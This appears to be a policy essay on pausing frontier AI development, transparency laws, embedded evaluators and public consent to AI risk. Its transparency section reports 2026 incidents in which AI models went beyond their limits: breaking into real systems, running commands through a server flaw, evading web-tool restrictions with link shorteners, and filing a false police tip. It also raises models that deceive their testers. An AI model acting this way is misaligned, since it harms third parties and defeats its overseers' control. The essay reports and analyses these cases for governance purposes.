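Safety research is unlikely to progress steadily, because researchers cannot study a system that does not yet exist. Bostrom's multiphase model therefore includes a burst of progress when developers first reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. In the model, safety work reduces risk at an annual rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the following five years, and 2 percent from then on.

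In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and until then safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a year. The best pause once AGI arrives is about nine months if today's risk is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, at either level of risk they would do best to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

This advice depends on the burst of progress, whose size Bostrom assumed rather than measured. It also requires developers who have raced to build AGI to stop just when the system is most valuable to them. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company is at most a few months ahead, so it would probably lose its lead during a pause of 1.3 years unless its competitors paused too.

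### Waiting for test results

A government need not fix the length of a delay in advance. In Bostrom's testing model, nobody knows the risk that the first AGI would kill everyone, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by a fifth. The probability that it fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five.

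Even such weak tests help, because the developer can launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent and lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent.

Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. OpenAI's staff did not do this after their alarm in June. The model also assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often. If a system can deceive its testers, repeated passes might be a reason for worry.

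### Danger during the wait

In Bostrom's models, the danger from the new system comes at launch. But the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before OpenAI had released its prototype, so delaying deployment would not have prevented it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two hazards. State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Pacing spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A pause stops the steps, but existing models remain dangerous. In Gan's analysis, extra time is therefore harmful in itself and reduces risk only if researchers learn something that makes later models safer.

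Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator could promise to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1 percent a month without delaying progress by more than a year, which could let a rival catch up. He takes his starting figures from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. It estimated that going at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

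He proposes that a developer first use all its computing power for safety research, then follow the original development path. Because computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, a developer that starts the path a year late can keep the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the computers this frees for more safety research. This plan cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

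The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the risk. Gan's model also shows why a pause order should specify how developers use their computing power. Under one option that the AI Futures Project lists, they would use all of it to serve customers, and the state hazard would continue while nobody worked on reducing it.

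### Gradual adoption

A technology usually spreads through an economy industry by industry, which gives people time to learn about its dangers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If a disaster occurs in the model, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some industries cannot switch back.

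Each year without a disaster makes it somewhat less likely that the technology is disastrous. Acemoglu and Lensman start from a 20 percent chance that it is, and assume that if so, the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance to about 8 percent. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where misuse would do least harm, and to add others slowly at first, then faster. In their example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

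Surprisingly, a more capable technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage when people misuse it. And when its benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, a short delay loses little of their total value. But if the damage in an industry is smaller than what the technology produces there, a more capable technology should spread faster.

Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax each industry for the expected harm its firms ignore. If it lacks the information to set those taxes, it could let low-risk industries adopt freely and make the others wait until a set date.

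Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many industries adopt a technology. If people discover dangers mainly by using it, the case for early use is stronger, at least where they can reverse its adoption. The model also concerns the spread of AI through the economy, not the development of more capable systems. Those systems could cause harm before any industry adopts them, for example if an agent escaped from a laboratory.

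In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both by using a technology and by waiting. Their regulator does not know what a firm has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best protection against the worst case. This limit caps how much the firm may scale up in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence comes in. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway. A firm that chooses to go slower than the cap does no harm, since it is guarding against bad news that would hurt society too. But the proof assumes that the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled up and can enforce the cap without exception.

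### Amodei's proposals for pacing

In September 2026 Amodei set out three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.
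3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he expects that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the formula, he is claiming that k has risen. This resembles Bostrom's burst of progress, except that Amodei expects it before AGI rather than after.

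The idea already had support inside the industry. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's proposal the day it appeared. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

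At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators become mandatory.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
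5. Pacing the frontier: developers may not go on to more dangerous capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and would keep developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness. None of this is law, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes AI legislation in Congress as largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control in January.

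The waiting period is the easiest proposal to evaluate because Gould and Bostock (2026) have estimated its effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delay would be this short because developers would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the estimate is right, most of the year or two of delay that Amodei wants would have to come from the fifth principle, which requires rules about when a model is safe enough. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that the science is ready for such judgments and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

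### The case for a ban

Amodei rejects stopping altogether as infeasible and undesirable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom describes their position, they think building superintelligence with anything like present knowledge would mean almost certain doom. They want an open-ended global treaty against advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. They do seem to favor building superintelligence after a very long delay.

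Whether a high starting risk justifies an indefinite delay also depends on how quickly safety work reduces that risk. In Bostrom's basic model, a starting risk of 99 percent means never launching if safety work makes no progress, but waiting only 16 years if it cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. By this standard, the case for an indefinite ban depends at least as much on pessimism about safety research as on pessimism about AI. If safety work achieves nothing and people discount the future at 3 percent a year, even a 50 percent risk justifies never launching.

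Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses an analogy to argue for stopping. A driver in thick fog knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is, so slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour is not enough, and the driver must stop. The analogy fits step hazard well because the drop is just as deep at any speed. It leaves out the possibility that safety research will lift the fog, as Amodei expects.

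The AI Futures Project takes a position between pacing and a permanent ban. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks fail, Lifland wants the United States to resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, while Amodei speaks of one or two. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040.

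### The case for speed

People who want faster progress can accept the timing formula and still prefer a short wait, because they think h is high or k is low. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so even a short delay could lead to many deaths. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people have the least to lose.

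Faster AI development may also reduce some risks. More capable AI could help people defend themselves against weaker AI used by criminals or careless developers, and against dangers unrelated to AI. A country that slows down alone may let a less careful rival build superintelligence first.

The argument that launching superintelligence sooner would save lives is much weaker if medicine can advance without it. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that aging will slow by 90 percent within five years, even if nobody deploys AGI. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, since most people alive today could still expect to see the launch. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is decades away. But the example gives people who favor a slowdown a reason to speed up medical uses of AI, since fewer people would die during a delay if the background risk of death were lower.

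### How a pause can backfire

The formula assumes that a government can choose T without causing other effects, but Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which an attempt to slow down could make matters worse.

During a pause, developers may move to countries with laxer rules or continue in secret. If the pause exempts national security, work may shift from companies to the military, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Parties to an international agreement may cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict.

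A pause can also come too early. If nothing seems to come of it, people may refuse another one later, when it would do more good. If people ignore warnings and no disaster follows, they may stop listening to those who gave them. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so capabilities could jump when it ends, and society would have had no practice with the stages in between. The ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose would limit this jump because it also covers algorithms and computing infrastructure, but it would need much more intrusive enforcement.

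The politics of slowing down can also go wrong. Regulators may impose requirements that appear to improve safety but don't reduce risk. Campaigns for a pause may make the issue so partisan that careful policy becomes impossible, or lead AI companies to unite in opposition and sideline their safety researchers. A temporary pause may become permanent, and the institutions that enforce it may push a country toward totalitarian rule.

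Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, and some exclude one another. For example, a pause that developers everywhere evade will not prevent superintelligence forever. He also allows that even a failed campaign could have benefits, such as more money for safety research. His list is more useful for choosing between kinds of pause than for rejecting them all. When a leading developer pauses by using up its own lead, the pause ends once a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent and needs no new enforcement powers. A government moratorium can last longer but risks bureaucracy and military exemptions. A worldwide prohibition with good inspection could close those exemptions but is the most likely to become permanent.

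### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the episode in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now runs its frontier training without live internet access. Eleven days is far too short for the safety research Amodei or Gan has in mind, but it can be long enough to repair a known fault. The pause also shows that a leading company can interrupt its most valuable work at short notice, which skeptics of voluntary restraint might have doubted.

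Anthropic's pause was longer but narrower. Amodei announced in November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, but other research continued. The AI Futures Project modeled the effect, and Lifland reports that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. A six-week pause in one stage causes little overall delay when researchers can continue with the rest of the work.

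Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. This is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require, but it would recur with every such model. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence, but they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the similar results do not independently confirm each other.

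Such small delays are poor evidence that the companies have slowed the frontier, but they may have made it safer. Anthropic's six weeks were meant to improve security and alignment, and fixing a serious flaw in that time could matter more than a few days' delay. Someone outside the company would have to see what its staff did with the time to know whether that happened.

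## Transparency of developers and governments

Transparency is the access of a named audience to the information it needs to judge a named actor. Judging how well Anthropic is using its pause, for example, would take access of this kind. Calling a company or a government "transparent" says little without answers to four questions:

- Who must see the information? An engineer at a regulator can use technical details that would mean nothing to most voters.
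- Whose conduct is in question? It may be a company that builds AI, or a government that tests or uses it.
- Which facts does the audience need? Test results and accidents bear more directly on transition risk than a model's electricity use does.
- How soon does the audience need them? A warning that arrives after an accident can only help prevent the next one.

Information reaches outsiders through four main channels, each with its own weakness:

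| Channel | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A developer or government tells everyone | Competitors and criminals can read it too, so the most sensitive facts stay out |
| Confidential reporting | A developer tells a regulator | The regulator sees only what the developer sends |
| Inspection | Outsiders examine records and systems themselves | It takes skilled people and real access |
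| Whistleblowing | An employee passes on information without the employer's permission | It depends on one person's knowledge and courage |

### How transparency is supposed to lower risk

The argument that transparency makes a transition safer has four premises:

1. The information exists, because someone has measured the danger or noticed the accident.
2. It is true.
3. It reaches someone competent to understand it.
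4. That person can act on it.

People can correct a danger sooner if all four premises hold, but if any one fails, the other three help little. For illustration, if each premise held in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 41 percent.

Transparency may also help when nobody acts on a particular fact, because a developer that expects scrutiny has a reason to be careful. But this effect also depends on the fourth premise, because developers will stop worrying about scrutiny if they never lose customers, staff, money or permission to operate as a result.

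### Aviation incident reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines, so it did not reach the TWA crew.

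The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes. Many hesitated because the FAA could also suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details, then alert the FAA and the industry to hazards. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

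AI developers could learn from near misses as aviation does, but they could not report them with the same anonymity as pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report would rarely hide which company it was. Voluntary reports also cannot measure how common a problem is, since they come only from people who chose to submit them.

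Aviation also shows how the fourth premise can fail. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that without a fix the software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The FAA had the information, the expertise to understand it and the legal power to ground the planes, but it did not ground them before the second crash.

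### Soviet secrecy and Chernobyl

In the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could, under some conditions, briefly raise its power instead. Engineers observed this in 1983 at a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The designers told other plants that they would restrict how operators used the rods, but did not follow through, apparently because they thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. Soviet authorities had also kept quiet about a 1975 accident near Leningrad in a reactor of the same design. On April 26, 1986, the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button without knowing that it could raise the reactor's power, and the reactor exploded.

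Secrecy did further harm after the explosion. The authorities waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, a town of almost 50,000 people next to the plant. They made no public announcement until the evening of April 28, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the radiation. Much of the danger came from radioactive iodine in milk. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, and about 93 percent is gone after a month, so a warning not to drink local milk helps most on the first day. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, and contaminated milk probably caused many of these cases.

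That August, Soviet scientists gave international experts in Vienna a long and surprisingly frank account of the accident. The scientists mainly blamed the operators, and the experts largely accepted this. In 1992 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency put much more weight on the reactor's design. The 1986 account was detailed, but the experts could not check it against independent evidence.

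Openness alone might not have prevented the explosion, since the designers already knew about the flaw and failed to act. But if the operators had known about it, they could have avoided the conditions that made it dangerous. No AI company has a Soviet censor's powers, but a company that builds, tests and reports on a system controls nearly all the evidence about it.

### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

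On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each test. The search missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January.

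Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as severe as the first four. People could not have read so many transcripts, but Claude's review is a weak safeguard if the reviewing model overlooks the same things as the model under review.

A second disclosure followed on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a model could not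 reach a university's scientific tool. The model found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used it to obtain the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server.

In the best-known case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site and submitted a tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched the suspect's description. The site gave no such description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but not to submit forms. The police found the tip in the site's records after Anthropic contacted them, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded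 it.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of that delay was in detection. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), though the company gives the date as October 8. So the first premise failed for most of the period, because nobody at Anthropic or the police had recognized what the tip was, even though both had a record of it.

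OpenAI has the same problem. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026), the company has been searching roughly 50 petabytes of data to find out what its agents did, and has alerted more than 100 organizations. A company that runs agents on this scale may not know about its own accidents unless it pays for monitoring that can find them.

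Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, but did not tell the public which organizations its models had affected. It said that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. Both are good reasons, but without the names, the public cannot check the company's statement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said that it showed the need for independent verification.

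Voluntary disclosure also makes companies hard to compare. Bot Mutiny reports that a Google model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a test in May, and that Google did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal asked about it. A reader who counted published incidents would have rated Google safer than it was.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

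| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Large frontier developers | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Publication | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk |
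| Confidential reporting | Summaries of the risks from using models inside the company | Information for a new state oversight office | The full framework and a detailed report on each model |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

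California relies more on publication, while the European Union relies more on confidential reports to its AI Office, which can ask for details that no company would publish. California's SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to do so. New York placed its oversight office in the department that already supervises the state's banks and insurers.

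None of these laws was designed for incidents like the false police tip. Under SB 53, a reportable incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. If the tip had counted, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before anyone noticed, because the reporting period starts only when the company learns of an incident or decides that one has occurred. A company that monitors its models less closely therefore has fewer incidents to report. The EU code's provision that signatories should look for serious incidents partly addresses this problem, and it matters more than a few days' difference in the deadline.

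Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 also leaves unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. They found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise and still continue development.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

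The most systematic measure of publication is an annual index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and its collaborators. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that companies adapt to many uses. The index awards up to 100 points for specific disclosures about how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. For the latest edition, in December 2025, seven companies reported on their own models, according to CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The Stanford team prepared reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI.

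*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after they released a model. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share nothing about the risks of their models or what they do to reduce those risks.

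The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates how much companies changed. The researchers revised the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In 2024, every company in the index also submitted its own report, which on average included previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators. Companies that stopped taking part could therefore lose points without withdrawing anything they had published.

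Customers seem to have more influence than public opinion over what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about data, labor and computing power. A bank that buys a model may need to know where its training data came from, and can choose another seller if the company won't say. People endangered by a model they never bought can't apply that pressure.

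A high score does not mean that a company is safe. IBM does not build the most capable models, so it has fewer dangerous secrets to keep, and the index counts many facts that have little to do with catastrophe. The index also lags behind the industry. Its latest edition covers models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and both companies have since released much more capable ones.

### Embedded evaluators and bank supervisors

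Inspection depends less than the other official channels on what a developer chooses to reveal, and embedded evaluators are a particularly thorough form of inspection. Amodei wants them to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He cites banking as a precedent, since American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. By November, Amodei reported, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

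Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the comparison. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires banks to admit supervisors and backs that supervision with heavy fines. An evaluator invited by a company has neither advantage. Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects that if evaluators earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and that if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

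The fourth Claude break-in is some evidence against the broadest form of this objection. Anthropic found it because its staff had to assemble transcripts for METR, which has no power to fine anyone. An outside evaluator can evidently uncover facts just by asking for complete records. But Anthropic wanted to find such incidents, so the case does not show what would happen if an evaluator asked for something the company wanted to hide. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

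Amodei's own proposals address part of the criticism, since he wants the law to require embedded evaluators. Evaluators would then have a legal right to stay, but their value would still depend on what they could demand and who received their findings.

Banking also offers a partial answer to the question of pay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets its money from fees it charges those banks. A bank that dislikes an examiner's report cannot withhold its fee. Governments could charge frontier developers similar fees and let a public body choose the evaluators. This would protect the evaluators' independence better than a contract with each company, but it would not close the gap in salaries.

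Karpf is right that inspection without enforcement is fragile, but the power to enforce does not guarantee results. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors at the Federal Reserve had that power and used it too slowly. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve later concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

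### What transparency costs

Publishing a security flaw before anyone has repaired it helps attackers, so software researchers usually tell the owner first and publish later, often after 90 days. AI developers could do the same with most incidents, so security is a better reason to delay publishing them than to keep them secret permanently.

Trade secrets are harder to handle, because a training method may stay valuable as long as competitors do not know it. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from their published documents, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A regulator can later check whether a company used the exception to hide something embarrassing. Openness between rival states is also difficult, since each may fear giving the other a military advantage.

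Some test results are dangerous to publish in full. The public can safely know that a model failed a safety test on biological weapons, but the model's answers might help someone build one. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because future models may learn the answers during training. Confidential reporting to a regulator suits such details better than publication, provided the regulator can store them securely and employs people who can interpret them.

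A company can also publish a long safety framework that changes none of its decisions, and readers may assume that the framework describes what the company does. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why, and that seven of the twelve frameworks earned no points for internal audits, in which a company's own staff check whether it follows its rules. Companies could easily publish a list of changes to their frameworks, with reasons, which would let readers see when a promise had become weaker without revealing trade secrets.

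A company that reports its own failures may suffer for it. Anthropic's disclosure led to critical headlines around the world, while companies that had looked less carefully had nothing to disclose. NASA's aviation reporting system avoids this problem by protecting the people who report. A law for AI could reduce penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and raise them for incidents that it hides. The law should not excuse the harm itself, because companies could then escape liability by reporting it.

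### What the public needs to know about governments

Governments test AI, decide which rules to apply to it, and use it themselves, so the public needs information about what they do, too. Chernobyl is a warning because the Soviet state ran the reactor, regulated it, and controlled the news about it.

A government's own tests can cause harm. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, published a report on an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the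 intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute has since changed its practice. Its report let outsiders see that its own choices had contributed to the incident, when it could have blamed the model alone.

The public would need to know whether officials tested each major model, which dangers they tested for, and whether the results changed the release. Officials can keep the exact test questions secret, but they should publish the standard they use to approve or block a model, because without it nobody can tell whether they treat companies alike. The United States government has so far refused to release information about its testing framework.

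Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched him to images of a shoplifter. He learned about the software from a remark detectives made while questioning him. A defendant who does not know that police used such a tool cannot challenge its mistakes. Police forces should therefore tell defendants when software helped to identify them, and publish which tools they use and how often those tools are wrong.

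Governments can publish less in wartime, since an enemy could exploit details about targets or weaknesses. But they can still say which kinds of military decisions AI informs, who must approve an attack, and whether investigators examine the software when civilians die. Present rules often require less. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems and lists high-risk police systems in a section of its register that the public cannot see. A legislature can partly make up for this by giving a committee access to secret information, but voters then have to trust the committee's judgment without seeing the evidence.

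## Public consent to a shared risk

People can know about a risk without agreeing to bear it. Someone living beside a chemical plant may have read every safety report and still object that nobody asked them before building it. The objection is stronger for advanced AI, because a catastrophe could reach everyone and people could not escape it by moving.

### Kinds of consent

Häggström's taxi driver, who wants to jump the gap in an opening bridge, could claim the passengers' consent in four different senses:

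- Individual informed consent means that each passenger understands the danger and freely agrees to it. Any one of them can stop the jump by refusing.
- Collective consent means that the passengers authorize the jump through a fair procedure, such as a vote, and nobody has a veto.
- Hypothetical consent means that the passengers would have agreed if the driver had asked them under suitable conditions, for example when they were calm and well informed.
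- Acquiescence means only that nobody objected. The passengers may have been asleep, or may have seen no way to get out.

Individual consent is the standard in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how this standard replaced an older ethic of trusting the doctor to know best. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, calls the research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

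This standard is hard to apply to a technology that affects everyone at once. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong examines plans to counter climate change by deliberately altering the climate. The parallel with AI is close because the effects would be global and long-lasting, and nobody could opt out of some methods. Wong thinks it is practically impossible to get explicit consent from everyone affected, but also finds the substitutes weak.

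One substitute is implied consent, which officials infer from what people already do. On this reasoning, people who accept the danger of driving have also accepted any technology that is no more dangerous. Wong objects that this requires an objective measure of risk, which nobody has when the probabilities are unknown. Implied consent also leaves the decision to the experts who infer it. An AI company would face similar objections if it treated its customers as having consented. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters has at most accepted the risks of that chatbot, not those of the more powerful system the company trains next.

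Hypothetical consent is the easiest kind to claim because it doesn't require asking anyone. But if a plan is so fair that any reasonable person would agree to it, its fairness justifies it, and the imagined agreement adds little. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery could at most establish hypothetical consent by showing what a rational patient would choose, but a real surgeon would still have to ask the patient.

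Wong argues more broadly that the kind of consent people demand depends on their idea of democracy. People who want citizens to take part directly in decisions will tend to insist on explicit consent. People who prefer to leave decisions to elected representatives may be satisfied if the public accepts the institutions. Wong does not choose between these views, so the analysis cannot settle what AI developers owe the public. But anyone who complains that developers are acting "without our consent" needs to say which kind of consent they mean.

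### The argument that developers need permission

According to the argument from consent, nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their permission. Advanced AI might kill everyone, and its developers do not have that permission, so they must not continue.

Häggström observes that even the reckless taxi driver asks the passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives may be at stake. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls this tyranny. According to the essay, Altman spoke in 2016 of letting much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, which OpenAI never created.

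Nobody needs permission to impose a negligible risk, but some developers have given alarming estimates of the risk from AI. Truthdig cites estimates of 25 percent from Amodei and 20 percent from Elon Musk for the chance that AI kills everyone. A developer who believes such a figure has a duty to ask the public for permission, even if other people think AI is safe.

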